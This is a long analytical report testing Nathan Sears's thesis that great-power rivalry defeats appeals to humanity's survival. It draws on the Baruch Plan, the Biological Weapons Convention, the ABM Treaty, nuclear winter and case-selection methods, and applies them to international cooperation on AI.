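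President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's work. He kept the proposed international authority but left mining and refining to private industry, and he wanted the first step to be a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States revealed anything comparable. He also added "immediate and certain" punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. Baruch expected violations to be easy to identify, because a government would break the rules by having its own uranium enrichment plant (Carnegie Endowment, 2005).

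Baruch presented the plan on June 14, 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite sequence. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months after the treaty took effect, and only then work out how to enforce the ban. Each country would set penalties in its own laws, and the veto would remain. The United States would have had to disarm before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing.

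Neither side changed its position. In October the Soviet diplomat A. A. Sobolev told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its policies "without any interference or control from the outside". On December 31 the commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still veto them in the Security Council, and by early 1947 the plan had failed. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

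Truman was interested in international control at the start of 1946, but Zaidi and Dafoe find that he gave up on it by the middle of the year, once he became convinced that concessions would not restrain Soviet foreign policy. He also saw little urgency, because General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, had persuaded him that the American monopoly would last a long time. Groves usually said twenty years, but the monopoly lasted only four. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, adds that Truman would not eliminate American bombs without a guarantee that the Soviet Union could not build its own.

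In August 1945, Stalin ordered a crash program to build a bomb. His cables show that in November 1946 he approved a call for "permanent international control" with special inspection bodies. The historian David Holloway, who examined the cables in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, does not think this apparent concession shows that Stalin considered an agreement possible or even desirable. Stalin also wanted to prevent the United States from gaining politically from its monopoly, and offering a reasonable-sounding alternative to Baruch's plan helped him do that. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would never have given up building his own bomb.

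### Whether different choices could have changed the result

The hopeful view is that the Americans missed a chance to cooperate with the Soviets on nuclear weapons. *Sharing the Atom Bomb* (2020) holds that if Washington had followed Stimson's and Acheson's advice, the United States and the Soviet Union "might well have reached an agreement" to check the spread of these weapons. According to Summerscales, the Soviets were cautiously interested in the Acheson–Lilienthal report and turned against the proposal only after Baruch changed it. Oppenheimer called Baruch's version "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement". He considered Soviet refusal an essential part of why the effort failed, but he also blamed American politicians for relying on the United Nations instead of approaching Soviet leaders directly.

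The American side made avoidable mistakes. Truman picked Baruch largely to please Congress and soon regretted it. Baruch then made the veto his main public issue, although critics including Acheson pointed out that it hardly mattered. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond as they liked, including by going to war, whatever the Security Council's rules. Secrecy also left officials badly informed. One military plan from January 1946 assumed that the air force had 196 atomic bombs, when the whole country had about seven.

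It is much less clear that better American choices would have changed Stalin's. He began his crash program ten months before Baruch spoke, so Baruch's amendments cannot have caused it. Historians cited by Zaidi and Dafoe think he was unlikely to accept any form of international control, because he did not much fear an arms race and would not tolerate foreign inspectors. Many American officials wanted the bomb to offset the larger Soviet army in Europe. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that failure was "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes, and that clearer and better-informed policymaking would probably not have prevented it.

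Both views contain some truth, because an agreement needed two governments. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the United States had a 10 percent chance of making an acceptable offer, and that Stalin independently had a 2 percent chance of accepting one. The chance of agreement would then be 0.2 percent. Wiser American policy might have raised the chance of an acceptable offer to 50 percent, making agreement five times as likely, but the chance of agreement would still have been only 1 percent. The hopeful view therefore depends on showing that a better offer would also have made Stalin much more willing to accept. The evidence for that is thin, partly because historians know less about Soviet decisions than American ones.

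Zaidi and Dafoe think that very different circumstances could have led to international control. They did not make the comparison with Sears's variables in this table, because they wrote before he finished his dissertation.

| What would have had to be different | What it changes in Sears's theory |
|---|---|
| The Soviet Union settles for a junior role in the world, perhaps because Stalin dies in late 1945 | Leaders' beliefs, and the rivalry itself |
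| The two countries' interests clash less in Europe and Asia | The rivalry itself |
| The two countries have equal conventional and nuclear strength | The distribution of power |
| Policymakers look further ahead and fear an arms race much more | Leaders' beliefs |
| The United States stops the Soviet program by force or coercion | The distribution of power |

The list supports the conditional version. Some of the changes would have weakened the rivalry, which suggests that it mattered, and others would have left the rivalry in place while altering one of Sears's variables. None of them would only have given different domestic groups more influence, so the case gives less support to that variable, although Groves's example shows how a powerful official can shape what a president believes.

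### What a fair counterfactual test requires

The two sides are partly answering different questions. *Sharing the Atom Bomb* is about an agreement to check the spread of nuclear weapons, while Zaidi and Dafoe write mainly about a working system of international control. Stimson's covenant might have achieved something modest even if the Acheson–Lilienthal plan was hopeless. A fair test has to specify the outcome, including whether governments only have to sign an agreement or the agreement also has to last.

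A counterfactual also has to name a change that somebody could have made at the time, and then follow the other side's likely response. It can suppose that Baruch dropped his demand on the veto, but not simply that policymakers became far more farsighted, because that leaves out how they would have become so. The date matters too. Stalin's program was well under way by June 1946, so Bohr's proposal of 1944 may have been a better opportunity than anything Baruch could have offered. But Soviet spies were already gathering information on the American project, and nobody knows whether an official announcement would have earned much trust.

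Testing the rivalry thesis would require removing the rivalry while leaving the other obstacles in place. This is difficult if those obstacles were enough to cause failure on their own, as they might have been. Zaidi and Dafoe treat the causes as connected, however, and mistrust between the United States and the Soviet Union clearly made inspections more dangerous for both. Britain offers a rough comparison. It was an American ally, yet it restarted its own program after Hiroshima and tested a bomb in 1952, so an alliance with the leading nuclear power was not enough to stop a country from wanting the bomb. But Britain also had reason to fear the Soviet Union, so its case does not show what governments would do without a rival.

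Finally, the test should allow that the outcome could have been different. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the episode is a single observation, and that one large shock to decision-making might have changed the result. They recommend studying how officials formed beliefs and reacted to information. They also conclude that the outcome was overdetermined, which is consistent with their warning only if the shock had to be very large, such as Stalin's death.

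### Pessimism without determinism

A defender of the rivalry thesis can give up the claim that failure is certain and remain pessimistic. A government that sees a one-in-twenty chance of agreement should not rely on getting one. The atomic case is good evidence that the chances in 1946 were at least that poor, but it is weaker evidence about AI. Zaidi and Dafoe note that the great powers of 1946 knew less about each other than today's do, and had more sharply opposed interests. On the other hand, private companies develop AI, the technology is already in use around the world, and no disaster has shown its dangers as Hiroshima showed the bomb's. Some of these differences make agreement on AI more likely and others make it less likely, so the odds from 1946 can't be applied directly to AI.

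An attempt with poor odds can also be worth making, depending on how much good success would do and what a country would give up by trying. In 1946 the American and Soviet bomb programs continued during the talks, so negotiating delayed neither country much. American officials worried, though, about revealing secrets, including how few bombs they had. Countries could likewise give up little by negotiating over AI if development continued in the meantime, but a country that paused on its own to encourage an agreement would take a larger risk.

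### Predictions that help to cause failure

A prediction of failure can make failure more likely if decision-makers hear it. Officials who expect a rival to refuse an agreement have little reason to offer good terms and some reason to build up their strength. The rival sees the buildup and the poor terms, and concludes that the officials never wanted an agreement. Futerman makes this kind of argument in charging that Aschenbrenner helps bring about the race he forecasts.

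In the 1946 negotiations over atomic weapons, too, each side's expectations gave it a reason to behave as the other expected. By the middle of the year American officials had stopped expecting an agreement and were negotiating for propaganda, to make sure the Soviet Union took the blame. After talking with Sobolev, Baruch's aide concluded that halting American bomb production would do nothing to make the Soviets accept inspections. According to Gromyko, Stalin was equally sure that Truman would keep his bombs.

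However, a prophecy is self-fulfilling only if events would have gone differently had people not believed it. Stalin's decision of August 1945 came before the American pessimism of 1946, so that pessimism cannot explain it. The expectation of failure probably made the negotiations less serious, but it was not the main reason they failed. The danger of a self-fulfilling prophecy may be greater for AI, because governments are less settled on their policies than Stalin was by 1946.

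The claim that rivalry always prevents cooperation could be self-fulfilling. Sears and Futerman wanted to explain why the world fails to protect itself, but an official who concludes from their work that rivals never cooperate has a good argument for joining the race that Futerman opposes. Analysts still need to report bad news, because a government that wrongly expects cooperation could be dangerously unprepared, but they can state the conditions on which a forecast depends. For example, they might warn that talks will probably fail while leaders fear each other more than they fear AI. This at least identifies a belief that evidence about AI's dangers might change.

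## Which cases were chosen and how they were scored

Sears's record of ten appeals is the obvious evidence for testing whether appeals to humanity's survival fail more often when the great powers are rivals. The strength of that evidence depends on which appeals he included, how he scored them, and how tense great-power relations were at the time of each one.

### Why failures alone cannot identify a cause

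Studying only failed appeals cannot show that great-power rivalry caused the failures. Suppose a researcher collects six failed appeals and finds that the great powers were rivals every time. They may also have been rivals whenever an appeal succeeded, and then rivalry cannot explain why some appeals failed and others did not. Political scientists call the mistake of choosing cases by the outcome one wants to explain "selection on the dependent variable".

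Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, points out that a researcher who studies only cases with the outcome to be explained collects only half the necessary information. In her main example, scholars had studied fast-growing economies such as Taiwan, South Korea and Brazil, noticed that all their governments controlled organized labor, and concluded that repressing labor helps an economy grow. Geddes scored countries on a four-point scale of labor repression and compared the scores with growth between 1960 and 1982. Among East Asian countries, differences in repression statistically accounted for 56 percent of the differences in growth. Across a much larger set of developing countries, the figure fell to 7 percent, because slow-growing countries repressed labor just as often.

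*Insights and Pitfalls* (Collier and Mahoney, 1996) discusses an example closer to great-power politics. In 1989, Christopher Achen and Duncan Snidal complained that case studies of deterrence, the prevention of an attack by threatening a costly response, dealt almost entirely with crises in which deterrence had already failed. Because historians seldom study attacks that never happened, readers of those studies could easily conclude that deterrence seldom works. A list made up mostly of failed appeals could likewise lead readers to conclude that cooperation seldom works.

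Collier and Mahoney nevertheless think some critics go too far in rejecting every study of a single outcome. Failures can rule out explanations. If one appeal failed while the great powers were on good terms, for instance, rivalry is not necessary for failure. Close study of a failure can also reveal a cause that nobody suspected. *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in* works this way, drawing lessons for climate engineering and possibly AI from the history of the atomic bomb alone. But Collier and Mahoney still advise researchers to include contrasting cases where they can.

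### What three detailed cases can support

Sears included successes as well as failures. Four of the ten appeals he studied were successes or partial successes, and he examined one of them, the ban on biological weapons, in detail. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* attributes the weakness of existing explanations partly to a general neglect of unsuccessful securitizations in earlier research, which Sears helped to correct.

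Three detailed cases can show how particular decisions came about, such as an official rejecting a proposal because he feared the Soviet Union. However, they cannot show how often that happens, and they are too few to separate the effects of Sears's three variables. Even if each variable could only be favorable or unfavorable, there would be eight combinations, and three cases can cover at most three. If all three variables were unfavorable in 1946 and favorable in 1972, comparing those years would not show which one mattered.

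AI adds less to the comparison than the other two detailed cases because its outcome was still open when Sears finished his dissertation in 2022. Geddes warns against drawing conclusions from the final years of a series, citing a study of inflation in Chile that went to press after two years of unusually low inflation. Inflation soon rose again. (Collier and Mahoney reply that the study's author, Albert Hirschman, had allowed for that possibility.) A researcher could have misjudged the ozone case in the same way. Chemists first warned in 1974 that industrial gases could destroy the ozone layer. Anyone who scored that appeal in 1982 would have recorded a failure because there was still no treaty, but governments agreed to cut the gases five years later.

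In 2022 it was safer to say that the appeal over AI had not yet succeeded than that it had failed, though it may well fail. That leaves two finished cases that Sears studied in detail, one failure and one success. They suggest a general claim about great powers but are too few to establish it.

### Ten appeals and the rivalry around them

The table below was compiled for this report. The outcomes and the dates of the three detailed cases come from Sears, as related by Belfield and Futerman. The other dates and all the ratings of rivalry are new estimates. "High" means the strongest states treated one another as likely enemies in a major war, "low" means they did not, and "moderate" means they remained hostile but were easing tensions or had not yet reached open confrontation.

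| Appeal | Dates | Sears's outcome | Overall rivalry | Reason for the rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International control of atomic energy | 1942–1946 | Failure | Low, rising to high | The United States and the Soviet Union were wartime allies until 1945 and opponents by the end of 1946. |
| Nuclear proliferation | 1961–1968 | Success or partial success | High | These years included crises over Berlin and Cuba, and the Vietnam War. |
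| Biological weapons | 1968–1972 | Success or partial success | Moderate | The superpowers still aimed nuclear missiles at each other but were negotiating limits on them. |
| Ozone hole | 1974–1987 | Success or partial success | High in the early 1980s, then moderate | Tension rose after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 and eased after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985. |
| Nuclear winter | 1983–1987 | Success or partial success | High, falling to moderate | A war scare in 1983 gave way to a treaty on nuclear missiles in 1987. |
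| Global warming | 1988–1997 | Failure | Low for most of the period | The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and no comparable rival to the United States had replaced it. |
| Prohibition of nuclear weapons | 2010–2017 | Failure | Low, rising to moderate | Relations with Russia worsened sharply after it annexed Crimea in 2014. |
| Artificial intelligence | 2014–2022 | Failure | Moderate, rising to high | The United States came to treat China as its main rival and restricted its access to advanced chips. |
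| Climate emergency | 2018–2022 | Failure | High | The United States and China fought a trade war, and Russia invaded Ukraine. |
| Biodiversity loss | 2019–2022 | Failure | High | As for the climate emergency. |

All four successes took shape during the Cold War, while the failures are more spread out in time. The attempt to control atomic energy began while the United States and the Soviet Union were allies, and the appeal over global warming failed in the 1990s, when no state could challenge American power. The campaign to prohibit nuclear weapons began in years far calmer than most of the Cold War. If overall rivalry were the main reason appeals fail, we would expect more of the successes to have come in calm years.

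The pattern looks stronger than it is. If four successes were distributed among the ten appeals by chance, they would all fall on those four Cold War appeals only once in 210 times. But the ten are not a random sample, nor are they independent, since four concern nuclear weapons and two concern the climate. Whoever rates the rivalry already knows the outcomes, which can bias the ratings. The pattern also depends on how the appeals are dated. Dating the biodiversity appeal from the 1992 convention on the subject, for example, would add another failure to the calm years.

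Cause and effect may also run in both directions, since relations around 1972 count as moderate partly because the superpowers were reaching agreements. The U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1969–1976, Volume E–2* describes the talks on limiting strategic arms as one of many arms-control initiatives of those years, along with the review of biological weapons. Collier and Mahoney mention a similar difficulty in research on whether democracy helps economies grow, because growth may itself affect which countries are democratic.

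A defender of the rivalry thesis could also point out that three of the four successes came when tension was easing. The table therefore cannot settle whether rivalry makes failure more likely.

### Overall rivalry and agreement on a single issue

Sears has a good reply to the table. According to Futerman, Sears attributes failure to a lack of consensus on the specific issue, and two states can be enemies in general while agreeing about one danger. The United States and the Soviet Union could confront each other in Europe and still want to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. On this reading, the four Cold War successes support the theory because they show great powers agreeing despite their rivalry.

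This is probably the fairest reading of Sears, but it makes the rivalry thesis much less useful for prediction. One now has to show, using evidence from before the outcome, that the United States and China are rivals over AI in particular, not just in general, and that this rivalry prevents them from agreeing about AI's dangers.

Counting every year since 1945 as a period of rivalry would not support the broader claim. Collier and Mahoney note that researchers need variation in a suspected cause as much as in the outcome. If the great powers were always rivals, their rivalry cannot explain why they banned biological weapons but failed to control atomic energy.

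The stability of power, one of Sears's variables, fits the table somewhat better than overall hostility does. From the 1960s to the mid-1980s two superpowers dominated world politics, and neither seemed about to overtake the other. Power was shifting quickly in 1946, and again as China rose. Global warming fits less well, because American dominance in the 1990s was fairly stable in the short run. This comparison is an inference from the table, not Sears's finding.

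### The Biological Weapons Convention

The ban on biological weapons is the only success that Sears studied in detail, so much of his comparison depends on it. The United States had run a biological weapons program since the Second World War, and by the late 1960s both superpowers had advanced capabilities. According to Tucker and Mahan's *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (2009), the American arsenal held two types of agent for killing people, three for incapacitating them, and two for destroying crops.

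The program was becoming a political problem. *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), a government study prepared for the president's advisers, attributed the controversy over chemical and biological weapons partly to incidents in their testing, transport, disposal and storage overseas. The American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam added to the controversy. The study also admitted that the United States had never had a fully developed policy on either kind of weapon.

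Richard Nixon became president in January 1969. That spring his defense secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for an immediate review, according to documents in the U.S. State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. The national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, recommended that Nixon order one. Kissinger also consulted Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist he ran into at an airport, who had earlier encouraged more than 5,000 scientists to sign a petition against developing biological weapons. The National Security Council overwhelmingly agreed that the United States did not need these weapons, according to the Nixon Foundation's admiring account, *The Biological Weapons Convention Yet Another Nixon Legacy* (2012).

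On November 25, 1969, Nixon renounced lethal and incapacitating biological weapons. In an order issued that day, the U.S. State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), he told officials to refer separately to a chemical warfare program and a biological research program instead of using the term "Chemical and Biological Warfare." The new terms reflected his policy of keeping chemical weapons but limiting biological work to research, including research on defense. In February 1970 Nixon extended the ban to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. The United States destroyed its stockpile of the banned weapons over the next three years.

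The usual explanation for why Nixon ended the US biological weapons program is that the weapons had little military value. Diseases take days to disable soldiers, and wind or infection can carry them back to the attacker. The United States also had better weapons, including nuclear weapons to deter an attack. But the program had not failed technically. According to *Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, Nixon ended it just when 25 years of work had "finally reached fruition".

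Nixon gave both kinds of reasons that Sears distinguishes. In his *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, he said that mankind already carried "too many of the seeds of its own destruction". In a written statement the same day, Nixon (1969) assured Americans that the decision would not leave them vulnerable to surprise attack, because intelligence agencies would keep watching other countries' programs. A summary in the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (2013) attributes the decision to international, domestic, bureaucratic and personal factors. This makes it hard to attribute more than part of the decision to the appeal to humanity.

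Nixon also endorsed a treaty that Britain had proposed that summer and that only Canada then supported. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its members promised never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but the treaty provided for no inspections. A government that suspected a violation could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any action. Baruch had demanded punishment that no country could veto, and the negotiators made agreement easier by leaving this out.

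The Soviet Union signed the convention and broke it. After the Cold War, the Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet offensive program had continued throughout. In New Paradigms Forum's *Biosecurity, Biological Weapons Nonproliferation, and Their Future*, the former American official Christopher Ford writes that the United States had long known this. If he is right, Nixon's reliance on intelligence was only half justified, because American agencies detected the violation but detection did not stop it.

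### Whether the ban counts as a success

Belfield doubts in *Nathan Sears* that the ban was a success, because the Soviet Union cheated on such a large scale. If the score measures agreement among great powers, the ban succeeded, and it also helped confirm the American decision to disarm. But Sears's own standard concerns the danger itself, and by that standard the Soviet program is a serious problem.

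A defender could answer that the danger might have been greater without the treaty, because the United States might have restarted its program and more countries might have built their own. "Partial success" would then be a reasonable score. The evidence is uncertain, though, because the United States had given up its weapons before the treaty existed, and nobody knows how many other governments would have wanted such weapons without the treaty.

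Rescoring the convention as a failure would reduce Sears's successes only from four to three, but it would make all three of his detailed cases failures, with AI only provisionally so. The objection about studying only one outcome would then apply to the most important part of his evidence after all.

Yet the same change might make his conclusion more plausible. Soviet leaders publicly accepted a ban for the sake of mankind while secretly preparing to fight their rivals, which is close to what he would predict when the national narrative prevails. But the lack of inspections may also explain the cheating, since it made cheating easier whatever the motive. Without evidence of why Soviet leaders chose to cheat, we cannot separate the effect of rivalry from that of weak enforcement.

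Other scores are open to dispute. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* holds that no attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons has succeeded, whereas Sears counted the appeals over proliferation and nuclear winter as at least partial successes. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* reports that most scholars want some system to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, but that critics think the existing one may have done more harm than good. The critics object to its central bargain, in which countries receive peaceful nuclear technology in return for not building weapons.

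Disagreements of this size can reverse a result. Collier and Mahoney reexamined Geddes's figures on labor repression and argued that adding three East Asian countries to one comparison and reinterpreting three Latin American ones would probably restore much of the relationship she had found missing. That comparison covered twenty-one countries, so two or three debatable scores matter even more with only ten appeals.

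### Agreements missing from the record

Belfield also suggests that Sears left out a success, the superpowers' agreement to limit anti-ballistic missiles. In *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability*, Deudney lists several other Cold War measures that are not among the ten appeals, including bans on nuclear tests and on nuclear weapons in Antarctica, in orbit and on the seabed.

Three of these agreements came early in the Cold War:

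- The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 reserved the continent for peaceful purposes, banned nuclear explosions there and allowed its members to inspect one another's stations.
- The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 ended American, British and Soviet nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The three governments signed it less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis.
- The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prohibited nuclear weapons in orbit.

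These treaties add to the evidence that rivals can restrain themselves, but not all of them belong in a record of appeals to humanity's survival. The test ban fits best, because scientists and campaigners had warned that radioactive fallout was harming people everywhere and that the arms race could end in a war nobody would survive. The ban on weapons in orbit fits less well. Sears had good reason to leave out the Antarctic Treaty, since few people thought that military bases in Antarctica threatened the human species.

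The omission of smallpox eradication is different because smallpox was a natural disease, and Sears was concerned with dangers that people create. The Soviet Union proposed a worldwide eradication campaign in 1958, the United States later gave it strong support, and the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980. The campaign shows that rivals could cooperate against a common danger. But cooperation over health did not end the rivalry over weapons, and the Soviet Union also developed smallpox for military use.

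Adding only these agreements would repeat the original mistake in reverse, by selecting successes. The list also omits Cold War failures. In 1961 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on principles for general and complete disarmament, but no treaty followed. They also never agreed during the Cold War to ban all nuclear tests, including those underground. If Sears had included failures like these, his Cold War record would have looked less successful.

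### What a better sample would contain

Geddes says that testing a hypothesis requires identifying every case to which it applies and finding a way to measure its causes and outcomes. For the rivalry thesis, these cases are all the credible appeals that presented a human-made danger as a threat to humanity and called for extraordinary action, whatever governments did next. Researchers could look for such appeals in speeches at the United Nations, statements by scientific academies and the records of peace and environmental movements, since searching treaties alone would miss most of the appeals that failed.

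Where possible, the people who rate the rivalry should not know the outcomes. One group could rate relations between the great powers year by year from defense plans, military crises and diplomatic contacts, while another scored the appeals. The researchers would also need a separate measure of rivalry over the particular technology or environmental problem to test Sears's narrower claim as well as the broader one.

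Seawright and Gerring (2008), in *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research*, warn that choosing cases purely at random causes serious problems in very small samples. For example, a researcher who drew three of the ten appeals in Sears's record at random would have a one-in-six chance of drawing only failures and a one-in-thirty chance of drawing only successes. One draw in five would therefore provide no contrast in outcome.

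A better sample would deliberately include both successes and failures under high rivalry, and both under low rivalry. Sears's ten cases include no clear success under low rivalry, which would be an especially important comparison for testing the thesis. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, which provides for inspections, is a possible candidate from the years of low rivalry, although its supporters seldom described chemical weapons as a threat to the whole species.

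Researchers should also check that the cases are similar enough to compare. Geddes tested Theda Skocpol's explanation of the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions on Latin American countries. Collier and Mahoney objected that Skocpol had limited her explanation to states without a colonial past. A critic could similarly object to combining weapons with environmental damage, because governments build weapons to use against rivals but usually cause environmental damage as a by-product of something else. AI could resemble either, depending on whether governments value it mainly for fighting or for economic growth, so researchers should report the results for weapons and environmental problems separately before applying them to AI.

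## Scientists, campaigners, companies and smaller states

Sears scored every appeal by what states did about it, and his first premise is that the strongest states decide the outcome. A researcher who studies only those states will naturally conclude that they decide everything. Testing the premise requires checking whether people without military power changed the outcome.

McDonald (2008), in *Securitization and the Construction of Security*, argued that securitization theorists attend too much to dominant speakers, usually political leaders, whom institutions recognize as entitled to speak for a state. He said they neglect how those people gained that position and how others were excluded. He also thought they focus too narrowly on the moment when a leader declares a threat. Ideas about security can build up over years, through television images or the daily routines of border officials,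 without anyone making a speech. McDonald feared that scholars who overlook this help to leave power "where it is".

McDonald was criticizing the Copenhagen School, and his criticism applies only in part to Sears. Sears made domestic groups one of his three variables, so he did not assume that leaders decide alone. But his theory accounts less well for foreign scientists who influence a government from outside, or for a company that can limit a dangerous technology without asking any government.

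### Four routes of influence

People outside the governments of great powers can affect a danger to humanity in four main ways:

- They can supply knowledge. An epistemic community, meaning a network of experts whose shared knowledge shapes how governments understand a problem, may be the first to notice a danger. For AI, more than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) and others, with an advisory panel that 29 nations, the United Nations and two other international bodies nominated.
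- They can link experts in rival states, who may trust one another's calculations more than their governments trust each other's promises.
- They can mobilize publics, whose votes and protests make a danger costly to ignore.
- They can control the technology directly, as a company does when it decides whether to train or release an AI model.

Knowledge, contacts and public pressure usually work by changing what a government decides. The owner of a technology can sometimes reduce the danger without a government decision, so the owner's direct control of the technology is the most serious challenge to Sears's premise.

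People outside government can also have influence. *Reclaiming nuclear politics?* (Van Munster and Sylvest, 2014) describes four independent thinkers, Günther Anders, John Herz, Lewis Mumford and Bertrand Russell, who attacked nuclear deterrence in the 1950s and early 1960s. Anders wrote that "Mankind as a whole is exterminable". A study of leaders' speeches would not include any of the four, yet the manifesto that Russell issued with Albert Einstein in 1955 led to the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met from 1957 onward. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* credits Pugwash with influencing several agreements, including the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty.

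### Arms-control experts and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

Anti-ballistic missiles are designed to destroy incoming warheads. American arms-control experts argued that these defensive weapons made war more likely, because a country that expected to stop a weakened counterattack might be tempted to strike first. Its rival would build more missiles to get through the defenses, leaving both countries poorer and less safe.

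In *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992), Emanuel Adler traced how this argument became policy. In his account, strategists and scientists at American universities and research institutes such as the RAND Corporation worked out a theory of arms control around 1960. The US government adopted their ideas as a basis for negotiation, and the ideas spread to the Soviet Union. In 1972 the two governments signed the ABM Treaty, which limited each side to two defended sites with up to 100 interceptors at each site.

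Soviet leaders at first resisted the argument. When Defense Secretary Robert McNamara urged limits on missile defenses at a 1967 summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, Premier Alexei Kosygin objected that offensive weapons were the ones to worry about. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) argues that Soviet scientists helped to change this view after discussing the matter with American colleagues at Pugwash and in a smaller bilateral group. In Evangelista's account, such contacts had uneven effects because few people could reach the Soviet leadership, but a leader whom they convinced could change policy quickly. American scientists could reach officials more easily but had to win over many more of them.

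The experts had help from residents near Boston, Chicago and Seattle, who protested against plans to put nuclear-armed interceptors close to their homes. In 1969 the Senate came within one vote of blocking the American system. The interceptors were also expensive and might not have worked, which could explain why both governments were willing to give up large defenses. It explains less well why officials came to see a defensive weapon as a cause of war, and Adler's account is most useful for explaining that change.

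The United States and the Soviet Union remained nuclear rivals between 1967 and 1972, so their rivalry alone cannot explain why Soviet policy changed in those years. But the experts succeeded by changing what each government thought its own security required, not by persuading them to put humanity first. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty also depended on both governments continuing to want it, and the United States withdrew in 2002.

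### Nuclear winter

In 1982 the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks calculated that smoke from the fires of a nuclear war could darken the sky. A year later five American scientists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, estimated in the journal *Science* that a large war could cool the interiors of continents to between −15 and −25 degrees Celsius. They discussed the results with Soviet scientists by satellite link, and Sagan wrote about them for a magazine that came with Sunday newspapers across the United States. The campaign combined new knowledge, contacts between rivals and public pressure.

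The leaders of both superpowers noticed scientists' warnings about nuclear war. In a 1985 interview, President Reagan said reputable scientists were warning that a nuclear war could "wipe out the earth as we know it". Mikhail Gorbachev recalled in 2000 that American and Russian models of nuclear winter had been "a great stimulus to us" to act. In 1987 the two men signed a treaty eliminating their countries' intermediate-range land-based missiles.

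These remarks show that the leaders knew of the research, but not that it changed their policies. Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons for years, and before the *Science* article appeared, he wrote in his diary that *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, had left him "greatly depressed". His reaction supports McDonald's point about images but makes the effect of the research harder to isolate. Gorbachev was speaking long after the events, and he had also faced a weak economy and the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident.

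American officials also used the nuclear winter finding to defend existing policy. In 1985 the Pentagon told Congress that it strengthened the case for deterrence and for research on missile defenses. The following year the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider published calculations showing much milder cooling and judged the original apocalyptic conclusions extremely improbable. The 1987 treaty came when the scientific case looked weaker than it had in 1983, though later models have again predicted severe cooling.

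The research probably gave two leaders who already wanted fewer nuclear weapons another reason to reduce them. Sears rates this appeal a success or partial success, which is easier to defend if it means that leaders took the warning seriously than if it means that the warning caused the reductions. Minutes or letters showing that either man changed a decision because of the research would strengthen the case for causation.

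### Two defeats for scientists and smaller states

The scientists who built the atomic bomb knew more about it than almost anyone but still lost the most important arguments about it. In June 1945 a committee under the physicist James Franck warned that a surprise attack on Japan would set off an arms race. In July, Szilard gathered about 70 signatures on a petition to Truman, who apparently never saw it. After the war the scientists helped put the American program under civilian rather than military control, but the effort to establish international control failed in 1946. In 1949 Oppenheimer and other government advisers opposed a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb, but Truman ordered the weapon's development three months later.

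The atomic scientists could explain the danger of nuclear weapons, but the US government owned the laboratories, the uranium and the secrets. It could also exclude a critic, as it did in 1954 when it revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance. The arms-control experts of the 1960s had no more formal power, but they had allies in office, and they were asking governments to limit a weapon of doubtful value rather than give up the most powerful one available.

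Smaller states tried a different approach with the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted conferences in 2013 and 2014 on what nuclear explosions do to people, and a coalition of campaign groups pressed for a ban. In July 2017, 122 states voted for the treaty at the United Nations. The Netherlands voted against it, and Singapore abstained. The treaty took effect in 2021, but no nuclear-armed state has joined. The United States, Britain and France said on the day it was adopted that they did not intend ever to join.

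Supporters hope that the ban will gradually make nuclear weapons shameful, even for states that have not joined it. McDonald argues that ideas of security develop over long periods, which gives some reason to wait before judging that hope. By Sears's standard, though, the appeal has failed so far, because the treaty has not removed any weapons from the states that have them.

Smaller states had more success when they asked for something the superpowers also wanted. Ireland began campaigning in 1958 for an agreement to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and the United Nations General Assembly unanimously adopted Ireland's resolution in 1961. The United States and the Soviet Union later negotiated most of the resulting treaty themselves. Ireland helped put the idea on the agenda, but it could not have forced either superpower to accept it.

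In AI, some smaller states also directly control something the great powers need. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of those chips. The Dutch and Taiwanese governments could in principle slow AI development by restricting supplies. But the Netherlands has restricted exports of ASML's best machines to China under American pressure, which shows how a great power can use a smaller state's control for its own purposes.

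### Private ownership of AI

American AI companies own the technology they develop, whereas the government owned the atomic bomb in 1945. The companies employ the researchers, hold the models and decide what to train next. The head of an AI company can order a model delayed, but an atomic scientist who wanted restraint had to persuade officials.

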